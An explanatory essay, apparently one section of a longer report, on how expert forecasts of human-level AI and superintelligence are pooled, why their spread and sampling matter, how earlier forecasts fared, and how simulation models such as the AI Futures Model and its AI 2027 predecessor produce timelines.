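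The median curve is a compromise for groups with a few extreme answers. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* finds that when experts are independent and well calibrated, the median curve is better calibrated than the mean of their probabilities (its probabilities match actual frequencies more closely). AI researchers read the same papers and see the same products, so their forecasts are hardly independent. The two question formats also gave median HLMI dates 17 years apart, so it is hard to regard the researchers' individual curves as well calibrated.

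For superintelligence, the mean of probabilities seems the safest default. Experts disagree about which view of the future is right, and averaging their probabilities keeps the rival views visible instead of replacing them with a date between them. Evidence from Metaculus raises some doubt, but it comes from questions that have already been settled, and superintelligence may be decades away.

### What the choice does to real answers

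The median and average dates for HLMI in the 2012–13 survey differ by 41 years because they come from two different rules among these. The median answer to the 50% question, 2040, lies on the median curve, while the average answer, 2081, is the mean of years at 50%. Seven people answered "never" to that question, and counting even one of those answers as an infinitely late date would make the average infinite.

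For the gap, Müller and Bostrom asked for probabilities instead of years, so their averages of 19% within 2 years and 62% within 30 are means of probabilities. A lognormal curve through those two points has a median of about 15 years. Using averages throughout would therefore add 15 years to 2081 and give 2096, compared with 2052 from the medians. The 2096 date would combine a mean of years for the first stage with a mean of probabilities for the second.

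The AI Impacts numbers have a similar mismatch. The 2047 date for HLMI comes from averaging probabilities, but the 10% and 60% for the gap between HLMI and superintelligence are median answers. A composite date built from them therefore mixes two ways of combining answers, even if the convolution is correct.

Averaging years would be useless for the AI Impacts data. In tabulating the 2023 answers, AI Impacts counted "never" as 100 million years, which made the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI about 457,000 years. Adamczewski writes that averaging years would place any probability of the event "essentially infinitely many years away".

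### Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey

Adamczewski kept the survey answers and changed how they are processed. He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones, took the median curve instead of the mean of probabilities, and combined the questions about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL). His comparison with the original method gives these dates:

| Question and pooling rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
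|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, median curve | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The published paper has 2116 instead of 2110 for the 50% date of FAOL, a small difference on this scale.

In the last column of the table, the combined curve reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either of the curves it combines. Merging the two questions can't explain this, because if Adamczewski had merged them but kept the mean of probabilities, the 80% date would be between 2110 and 2843. The new fitting barely changes the results, so the earlier date must come almost entirely from the median rule.

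The median rule has this effect because the median does not depend on how doubtful the minority is. If 60% of respondents are certain that full automation will have arrived by some year, and the other 40% give it a 10% chance, the median is 100% and the mean is 64%. Adamczewski found that, for every milestone he plotted, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it. The median therefore gives a more confident forecast, with later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones.

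For FAOL, the real answers resemble the two-expert example. One large cluster of respondents puts the probability of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 near zero, and another puts it near 100%. This makes the median unstable, because a small change in the size of either cluster can move the median from one cluster to the other. Adamczewski found no such strong split for HLMI.

He also tried the geometric mean of odds, which failed for much the same reason as in the example. In almost every year, many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and many respondents entered those values themselves. Rounding also affects the result, because standard software can store a number extremely close to zero but rounds a number equally close to one up to exactly one. This gives confident optimists undue weight relative to confident sceptics.

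One way round this is to limit how extreme a probability can be, for example by treating everything below 1% as 1% and everything above 99% as 99%. But the choice of limits strongly affects the result. In the two-expert example, the pooled probability by 2032 is 3% with limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, 9% with limits of 1% and 99%, and 25% with limits of 10% and 90%. The last figure equals the mean of probabilities. Adamczewski noticed that in the survey data, too, the mean of probabilities behaves roughly like the odds rule with limits of 10% and 90%. He considers those limits extreme, since the survey itself asked respondents for their 10% and 90% dates.

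Adamczewski is highly confident that the flexible curves are an improvement, but they have minimal effect on the results. He rates his confidence in median pooling, which has a large effect, as "very low". He chose it because it gives the same result whether forecasts are pooled vertically or horizontally, and he calls the original mean of probabilities a reasonable option.

He is moderately confident about combining HLMI and FAOL. More people answered about HLMI, 1,714 against 774, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight instead of giving HLMI 69%. He expects readers to remember one headline result whatever the authors do, and to pick the one that suits them if there are two. Most of the citing articles he counted gave only the HLMI date, which supports his expectation that readers will remember one result.

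Weighting the two questions equally is still a judgement about how well each captures what respondents believe, and other answers in the survey favour HLMI. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own research area had come since they started working in it. Extending those rates of progress without acceleration gave a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This check is rough, because reaching human level in one research area is much easier than in all of them, but it weakens the case for treating the FAOL date as an equally good measure.

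Adamczewski's suggested summary attributes the 20% and 80% dates to "the median expert". He acknowledges that this is a simplification, since no expert answered a question about either year. The median expert may also be a different person in 2048 than in 2103, just as the 2040 and the 20 years came from different experts in the first example.

The original method has advantages that the reanalysis gives up. Grace and colleagues average probabilities, so every respondent's doubts count in every year, and a large sceptical minority keeps the curve well below 100%. A "never" answer doesn't distort the average, and nobody has to decide which probabilities are too extreme to believe. They also used the same pooling rule in the 2022 and 2023 rounds, so it can't have caused the 13-year shift in the HLMI date. Reporting separate curves for HLMI and FAOL makes the results harder to summarise in a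 headline, but it lets readers see a contradiction between the two forecasts that they can't see in the single date of 2073.

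## What the spread of expert opinion shows

A pooled curve can be wide because each expert is unsure or because the experts confidently disagree. Suppose a pooled curve gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. That average could come from every respondent saying 50%, or from half saying 0% and half saying 100%. Knowing which respondents to believe would help only in the second case.

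### Doubt within people, disagreement between them

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. When we pool experts by averaging their probabilities, the variance of the pooled curve has two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' mean dates

In the pooling example, one expert spreads their probability evenly over 2027 to 2037 and the other over 2070 to 2110. An even spread over L years has a variance of L² ÷ 12, so their variances are 8 and 133, which average 71. Their mean dates, 2032 and 2090, are each 29 years from the midpoint, so the variance of the means is 29² = 841. Disagreement between the experts therefore accounts for 841 of the total variance of 912, or 92% (own arithmetic, like the other calculations below without a named source).

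Real survey dates don't suit this formula, because a few very remote years dominate the result. In the 2012–13 survey, Müller and Bostrom report a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 153 years for the 50% dates for HLMI. A second version of the formula avoids the problem by asking only whether the event happens within a fixed period. If pᵢ is expert i's probability that it does, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities, then:

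p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The left side is the total uncertainty, which is greatest when p̄ is 50%. Müller and Bostrom published the two numbers we need to split this uncertainty for the gap between HLMI and superintelligence. On average, respondents gave a 62% probability of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points.

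- Total uncertainty: 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236
- Disagreement between respondents: 0.35² = 0.123
- Respondents' own doubt: 0.236 − 0.123 = 0.113

Disagreement among respondents accounts for 52% of the uncertainty, so knowing which respondent to believe would remove about half of it on average. For superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI, respondents gave an average probability of 19%, with a standard deviation of 24 points, and disagreement accounts for 37% of the uncertainty.

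### How far apart the experts are

AI Impacts' reanalysis of the 2023 survey combines the forecasts for tasks and occupations and puts the chance of full automation by 2048 at 20%. A quarter of respondents put it at 1% or less, and another quarter at 60% or more. For 2103, the middle half of respondents ranged from 25% to 100%.

These figures come from fitted curves, but the raw answers are just as far apart. The next table covers the middle 70% of answers to each question.

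| Question in the 2023 survey | Low end | Median | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until HLMI has a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Years until FAOL has a 50% chance | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

A typical person's uncertainty runs from a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years to a 90% chance within 50 years, a range about as wide as the disagreement in the first row.

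When the organisers asked for the chance that machines could replace a retail salesperson by 2043, the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 90%. Respondents disagreed this widely about a single ordinary job, so the vagueness of "human-level AI" can't fully explain the spread in their forecasts.

Respondents also disagreed about how soon superintelligence would follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in the 2016 round, the middle half of respondents gave superintelligence between a 1% and a 25% chance of arriving within 2 years of HLMI.

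### Why the band around the average is so narrow

Grace and colleagues plot the pooled HLMI curves for 2022 and 2023, each with a shaded band showing the 95% confidence interval. The 2023 band is thinner because that survey had more respondents, which let the organisers estimate the average more precisely. The individual predictions had not converged, and Grace and colleagues warn in the caption against reading the thinner band as a sign of closer agreement.

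For the 2016 survey, the organisers calculated such a band by resampling. They picked respondents at random, allowing repeats, recalculated the average curve, and repeated this 10,000 times. The band contains the middle 95% of the results for each year, so it shows how much the average might have changed if a different set of similar researchers had replied.

The 95% confidence interval for a simple average extends about 1.96 × s ÷ √n on either side, where s is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of respondents. If s is 35 points, as it was for Müller and Bostrom's 30-year question, the interval is ±5.3 points for 170 people, ±2.5 for 738 (the size of the 2022 survey) and ±1.3 for 2,778 (the size of the 2023 survey). The real intervals for those two surveys are wider because not everyone received the HLMI question. Still, the interval can halve when more people respond,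 even if they disagree as much as before.

A band of one or two points around 20% is possible even if a quarter of respondents said less than 1% and another quarter said more than 60%. The band also leaves out any error from the question's wording or from people not replying.

### Who was asked, and who answered

Müller and Bostrom's four groups had composite dates decades apart with a lognormal gap, and the same is true with a straight-line gap.

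| Group | Response rate | Share of invitations | Share of responses | Composite date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 65% | 20% | 42% | 2055 |
| Philosophy-of-AI conference | 49% | 16% | 25% | 2072 |
| Greek AI association | 10% | 46% | 15% | 2077 |
| Most-cited authors | 29% | 18% | 17% | 2080 |

The same method gives 2059 for the whole sample. This date is so early because 72 of the 170 responses came from the AGI conferences, whose participants replied at a far higher rate than the other groups. If all four groups had replied at the same rate, the Greek association would have supplied nearly half of the responses and the AGI conferences a fifth, and the overall date would almost certainly have been later.

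The groups hardly disagreed about the near future. Their median dates for a 10% chance of HLMI all fell between 2020 and 2024. They differed in their 50% dates and, most of all, in the gap.

No mix of these groups is neutral. The AGI participants had thought most about general AI, but they had chosen to attend a conference devoted to building it. The most-cited authors had the strongest research records, mostly for work on narrower problems. According to Müller and Bostrom, the philosophy-of-AI participants were often critical of claims of easy progress.

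A more recent comparison shows the effect of recruitment more clearly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. Most of them found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, using the same definition as AI Impacts. AI Impacts' survey of published researchers, conducted at about the same time, gave a date of 2042. Part of the 12-year difference may come from comparing a median answer with a pooled curve, but most of it is probably due to who was surveyed.

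Even within one list of conference authors, forecasts differed with respondents' backgrounds. In the 2016 survey, the pooled forecast for HLMI was 30 years for respondents with first degrees from Asia and 74 years for those with first degrees from North America. For the two countries with the most respondents, it was 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Grace and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2022 and 2023.

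The 2016 organisers also estimated the effect of region while holding gender, citations, seniority and question format constant. North Americans still predicted a wait about 2.9 times as long as Asians did, while switching the question format changed the predicted wait by a factor of only 1.4. Citations and seniority had no clear effect.

As with Müller and Bostrom's groups, the regions differed most on distant events. The Asian and North American forecasts were 10.2 and 10.6 years for automating truck driving, but 104 and 169 years for automating all jobs. Nobody has explained the pattern, and many of the Asian respondents were working outside Asia when surveyed. Where someone first attended university is poor evidence about when HLMI will arrive. If forecasts differ by decades depending on it, they must partly reflect something other than technical knowledge.

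### The people who said no

Hubert Dreyfus, who refused to take part in the 2012–13 survey, thought that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". The invitation had asked people to reply "even (or especially)" if they considered the exercise futile, so the appeal failed to persuade at least one of the people it was meant for.

Müller and Bostrom obtained answers from three of 28 non-respondents, and these answers point in opposite directions. The two from the group of most-cited authors put a 50% chance of HLMI at about 2025 on average, 25 years before their group's median. The third, a philosophy-of-AI participant, chose a date at least 35 years after that group's median. (The paper's comparisons with the group's average and median imply two different dates, 2083 and 2103.) Müller and Bostrom didn't follow up with the AGI group, because it already seemed biased in the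 opposite direction, or with the Greek association, because they couldn't tell which members had replied.

The 2016 organisers ran a better check by looking up public information about 399 randomly chosen authors who hadn't replied and comparing them with the respondents. On average, the respondents had fewer citations (about 2,700 against 4,500) and less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). Neither citations nor seniority predicted HLMI dates, so these differences probably had little effect on the results. But public records don't show what people believe about AI, so the check can't reveal whether sceptics or enthusiasts didn't reply because of their opinions.

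To prevent this, the organisers of the AI Impacts surveys kept the subject out of the invitation as far as they could. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that people with a cause weren't heavily overrepresented. It also means more than nine in ten respondents hadn't thought extensively about the question.

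The response rate was 15%, so the answers of the other 85% could in principle move the median of the whole population to almost any year. The checks make a large bias less likely, but they can't limit how large it could be.

### Thousands of answers, a handful of independent forecasts

The average of many guesses is often closer to the truth than a single guess, because some people guess too high and others too low. Errors that everyone shares don't cancel. Suppose each forecast has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ. The sum of n errors then contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

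σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n]

As n grows, the second term disappears and the first stays. The average of m independent forecasts would have a variance of σ² ÷ m, so n correlated forecasts are worth:

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

For the 1,714 people who dated HLMI in 2023 and a correlation of 0.3, this is 1,714 ÷ 514.9, or about 3.3 independent forecasts.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,714 people |
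|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,714 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody can measure these errors before HLMI arrives. But a correlation well above zero is plausible, because AI researchers learn the same ideas and watch the same product launches. Their combined HLMI date moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were conducted before and after ChatGPT's release. Even at a correlation of 0.1, adding respondents beyond the first hundred barely improves the combined forecast.

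The spread of answers can't reveal a shared error. If everyone's date is 20 years too late, the dates differ from each other by as much as they would if the average were right. Respondents can account for the possibility that the whole field is mistaken only through the uncertainty in their own forecasts.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some milestones in the 2016 survey were near enough to check. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, examined 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, about six and a half years after the survey. He judged that 10 had been achieved, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and that the experts had expected about 9.

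He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.19. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.27 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long.

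This result is respectable but modest. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and so gave every task a 31% chance, would have scored 0.21.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same forecasts and found six too early and six too late. He also graded the 2022 survey, which repeated the tasks, and it did much worse. AI achieved nine tasks earlier than the experts' median dates and none later.

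The score of nine to zero exaggerates the failure. Alexander was writing in 2023, and every median date in the 2022 survey was still in the future, so no task could yet have been late. His other findings are stronger evidence that the forecasts were poor. The experts had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, at most about three of the 32 tasks would have been achieved that early. Some had already been achieved when the organisers sent out the survey. An AI program beat champion poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this to happen in 2027. ChatGPT achieved another five tasks about three months after the survey, though the experts had expected them to take 4 to 10 years.

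Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy or a hard problem, whatever the current year is. If the predicted wait had stayed the same between 2016 and 2022, the median task's predicted date would have moved six years later, but it moved only three. The predicted date for HLMI has moved earlier. The wait fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to about 18 in the December 2024 survey, a drop of 27 years over an eight-year period.

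The largest comparison of experts with practised forecasters began in 2022, when 169 experts and forecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scores their forecasts on the 38 questions with known answers. Four of these questions concerned AI. Three were about test scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about the year an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

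| Outcome | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold level by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions. Their errors were correlated, because anyone who underestimated large language models in general would have got all four wrong. The groups weren't simply cautious about technology, since they overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

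Experts' forecasts were still too low three years later. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader points out below the post that there were only 15 problems, so 33% means five, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. The forecast was clearly too low, but the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest.

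The AI Digest's respondents, most of whom expected HLMI soon, predicted test scores better than revenue. Epoch AI reports that their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on two tests of AI ability, too low on two and too high on one. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

### Experts, forecasters or neither

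On the tournament's AI questions, experts gave the actual outcomes two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, on average, which favors the experts on AI. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts also give different answers when the wording changes, as they did with the two formats and the two descriptions of full automation.

Superforecasters have a record of careful probability estimates, but mostly on other subjects. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in 2022 they gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060, and a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. The experts put the chance of Bostrom's affirmation at 9%. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* gives those superforecasters little weight because they answered before ChatGPT, were badly wrong about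 computing power, and had qualified by forecasting near-term politics. The first objection is weaker for newer forecasts. In the institute's 2026 panel, the superforecasters' conditional date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'.

Metaculus doesn't settle the matter either. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 of its resolved questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule, but by a smaller margin on the AI questions.

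The case for deferring to neither group is that individual experts and superforecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The median forecast of all participants was much better than a typical individual's and may have beaten the first rule, but it didn't beat the second. For superintelligence, however, there is no agreed quantity whose trend we could extend. Formal models don't remove the disagreement either. Grace and colleagues list several whose median dates for advanced AI range from 2052 to beyond 3000.

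The evidence so far doesn't support favoring the long-range dates of whoever did best on short-range questions. In the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. Among the AI Digest's respondents, those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate. One reason, Epoch AI suggests, is that two people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about how much the tests have to do with HLMI.

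The most defensible choice is to give weight to both groups, with somewhat more for AI experts on questions about the next few years, and to keep the full spread of answers. No one's forecasts of dates decades away have proved reliable enough to justify ignoring everyone else's.

### From short-term misses to distant dates

Since 2022, forecasters have more often underestimated AI than overestimated it. This is a reason to move some probability towards earlier dates for HLMI, but we can't work out from these misses how many years to subtract. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a result that the median expert expected to take five years came almost immediately. Shortening the 18-year wait for HLMI in the same proportion would put it about a year away at most, but five programming problems are too little evidence for that conclusion.

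Moving the 2042 date earlier because the 2022 respondents underestimated progress also risks counting the same evidence twice. Respondents to the two later surveys had seen that progress, and the HLMI date moved earlier in both, so they have at least partly made this correction already.

Levermore found that AI progress up to 2023 was faster than expected in writing and coding and slower in games and robotics. HLMI, as the AI Impacts surveys define it, arrives only once AI can do the tasks where progress is slowest. Fast progress in coding therefore brings the HLMI date forward only if it also speeds up the slow areas, for example because AI systems take over part of the research.

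These track records cover test scores, narrow tasks and revenue, so they are relevant at most to the first stage of a composite date, the arrival of HLMI. Nobody has a track record on the second stage, the gap between HLMI and superintelligence, because forecasts of that gap can't be scored until HLMI exists.

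## Forecasts that simulate every stage

Survey organisers ask for a date and a gap, and leave readers to combine them. Some forecasters instead model the whole path from today's AI to superintelligence. They give each uncertain quantity a range of possible values, and a computer draws one value from each range and calculates when superintelligence would arrive. The computer repeats this many times, and the middle of the resulting dates is the median date. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo simulation.

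Each simulated date already covers both stages, so forecasters don't have to add medians. The stages also depend on each other when the same quantity affects both.

### How a shared input links the stages

Suppose the work needed for HLMI would take 5, 10 or 20 years at the usual pace of research, and the work from HLMI to superintelligence would also take 5, 10 or 20 years (the numbers are invented). The computer draws these two amounts separately. It also draws the pace of research, which applies to both stages and can halve the times, leave them alone or double them. One run might go like this:

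1. The pace is slow, so all times double.
2. The first stage needs 10 years of work, which becomes 20.
3. The second stage needs 5 years of work, which becomes 10.
4. The total is 30 years.

Each quantity has three equally likely values, so there are only 27 possible runs, and we can count them all instead of drawing at random. The second row of the table gives the results when each stage's pace is drawn separately. This calculation is our own, as are the others below without a named source.

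| | Median total | 10 years or less | 60 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pace for both stages | 20 years | 19% | 11% |
| A separate pace for each stage | 25 years | 11% | 6% |

Each stage on its own has the same probability curve in both rows, with a median of 10 years. Sharing the pace shortens the median total by five years and makes both very short and very long totals more likely. This result doesn't require choosing a correlation between the stages.

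### From an automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project is a small research group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how a leading AI company might automate its own research. The model has five main milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can replace the company's entire coding staff |
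| Superhuman AI researcher | Can fully automate AI research and development, with judgement as good as the top human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the company's top researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds its median researcher |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

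None of these is HLMI as the surveys define it. TED-AI comes closest, but its definition doesn't include physical work or require the AI to be cheaper than people.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate when the automated coder will arrive by extending a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess how long a horizon an automated coder would need. They also allow for changes in the trend, since growth in computing power and staff may slow down, AI may speed up its own development, and each doubling of the horizon may be easier than the last.

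After the automated coder, the main quantity is "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Automated coding makes experiments quicker to set up, but running them still requires the company's limited supply of computers. Progress to the superhuman AI researcher therefore depends on how good the AI's taste already is and how quickly it improves. From there to superintelligence, AI does all the research, and the rate of progress in the model depends on how the AI's improving taste compares with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

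Some of these quantities affect the path both before and after the coding milestone, so when the milestone arrives early, the gap after it tends to be short. The project shows this with the superhuman coder, a milestone from its earlier model that is slightly more demanding than the automated coder. Research taste feeds back on itself at least as strongly as in the earlier model in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027.

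This link is partly an assumption, however, because Kokotajlo and Lifland specified in advance that fast improvement in coding tends to go with fast improvement in taste. Kokotajlo also doubts the result, because a late start could leave a compute overhang.

### How much of the forecast is judgement

The project says that only some of the model's inputs come from data, and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Its members then adjust the output for whatever they think the model leaves out. These are Lifland's adjustments from December 2025:

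| | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for the automated coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| 90% date for the automated coder | 2062 | 2085 |
| Superintelligence within 1 year of the automated coder | 26% | 30% |
| Superintelligence within 3 years of the automated coder | 43% | 60% |

He moved the first milestone later mainly because the model may contain unknown mistakes and because a shortage of training data could slow progress. He made the later stages faster because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

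These adjustments matter most for the gap between the automated coder and TED-AI. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland puts his median for the automated coder about 1.5 years later than the model's and his median for TED-AI 1.5 years earlier. His TED-AI median is January 2035, so the model's must be about mid-2036. The two milestones are about 5.5 years apart in the model and 2.5 years apart in his own forecast, so his adjustments shrink the gap by more than half.

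Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides. He gave a 6% chance that AGI, which the project defines as TED-AI, would still not exist in 2050.

### The latest medians

Both men have changed their median dates for AGI a good deal, according to the project's record. Some of the older entries are reconstructed from forecasts that used slightly different definitions.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
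|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 (before December) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Their ranges are much wider than the distance between their medians. Lifland's 10% date for the automated coder was mid-2027, and his 90% date was 2085. Since superintelligence comes after the automated coder, his 90% date for superintelligence can't be earlier than 2085.

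Forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. One reason was a newer version of METR's time-horizon measurements. The AI Futures Project's summer 2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier still.

The summer update also introduced two new ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The project trusts the uplift method most. In its simplest version, the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's middle estimates are that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

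1. The extra speed has to grow from 2 − 1 = 1 to 20 − 1 = 19.
2. This takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings.
3. At 5 months each, they take 21 months, which leads to the spring of 2028.

The same calculation would give 33 months if AI made today's programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range in a METR study that Kokotajlo cites. METR thinks the study's figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

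Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue give almost the same date. This is weaker support than agreement among independent forecasts, because the same people chose the inputs for all the methods and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that matched their existing views. Brendan Halstead, another member of the project, thought the model was overconfident. He lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

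The update also clarifies that the dates now assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it down. Previously, the project's documents implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, but some of its members assumed there would be none. Someone who thinks a pause is likely should therefore expect later dates than the project's.

### The most likely year is not the median

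In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence before the end of 2027. Its authors' median dates for AGI were 2028 and 2031, though many readers took the story's date as the one they expected.

The year 2027 was their modal, or most likely, year. Lifland explains in AXRP's *50* (2026) that the scenario's timeline also roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. His median moved to 2028 before publication.

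As in Alexander's forecast, a long tail of late dates puts the mode before the median. Lifland's forecast of December 2025 shows how far apart the two can be. A lognormal curve that starts in January 2026 and passes through his 10% date (1.5 years later) and his median (6.5 years later) has a standard deviation of 1.144 on the logarithmic scale. A lognormal curve peaks at its median multiplied by e^−σ², where σ is that standard deviation:

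6.5 × e^−1.31 = 1.8 years

On this curve, the most likely time for the automated coder to arrive is therefore late 2027, almost five years before the median of mid-2032. The chance that it arrives in the 12 months around the peak is only about 10%. Lifland's actual 90% date is much later than the curve's, so the calculation is only a rough guide to his views.

This kind of model naturally produces long tails. A member of the AI Futures Project explains that the project expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years. If the automated coder hasn't arrived by then, every remaining step takes longer, and the possible dates spread over more years.

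Several newspapers exaggerated how much the forecasts had changed because they confused the two measures. According to the AI Futures Project, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others compared the old modal year with a new date calculated from median inputs. Some also attributed Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

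Setting every input to its median gives a third date, which can differ from both the mode and the median of the simulations. The project warns that the difference from the median is sometimes significant. Adding two survey medians is unreliable for the same reason.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The best-known criticism of the model behind *AI 2027* is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). titotal, a computational physicist, examined the model's assumptions and its roughly 300 lines of code. Lifland checked the article for errors before it was published, and he released an updated model while titotal was finishing the article. titotal wrote that the update addressed some of the objections but that most still stood.

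According to *The practical value of flawed models*, much of the critique concerns the "superexponential" curve for time horizons, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. To see why this matters so much, suppose AI can now do tasks that take a person one hour, and the next doubling takes 4 months.

| Horizon needed for an automated coder | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
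|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 44 months | 27 months |
| 200,000 hours | 70 months | 34 months |
| Unlimited | never | 40 months |

On the superexponential curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The date therefore depends largely on the forecaster's choice of curve and hardly at all on how difficult the tasks have to be.

By December 2025 the AI Futures Project had replaced the model and listed several faults in the old one. The old model did not account for software research becoming harder as it advances. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder, partly because of a bug, and left out the computing power that experiments need. With median inputs and superexponential growth, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

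| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for various inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power needed for experiments | 1 year |

The project says that these improvements to the model changed its members' views more than new evidence about AI did. The new model gives only a 9% chance of a superhuman coder by the old model's median date. The old simulations may have varied the inputs in thousands of ways, but every run shared the same faulty structure, so their range couldn't reflect that error.

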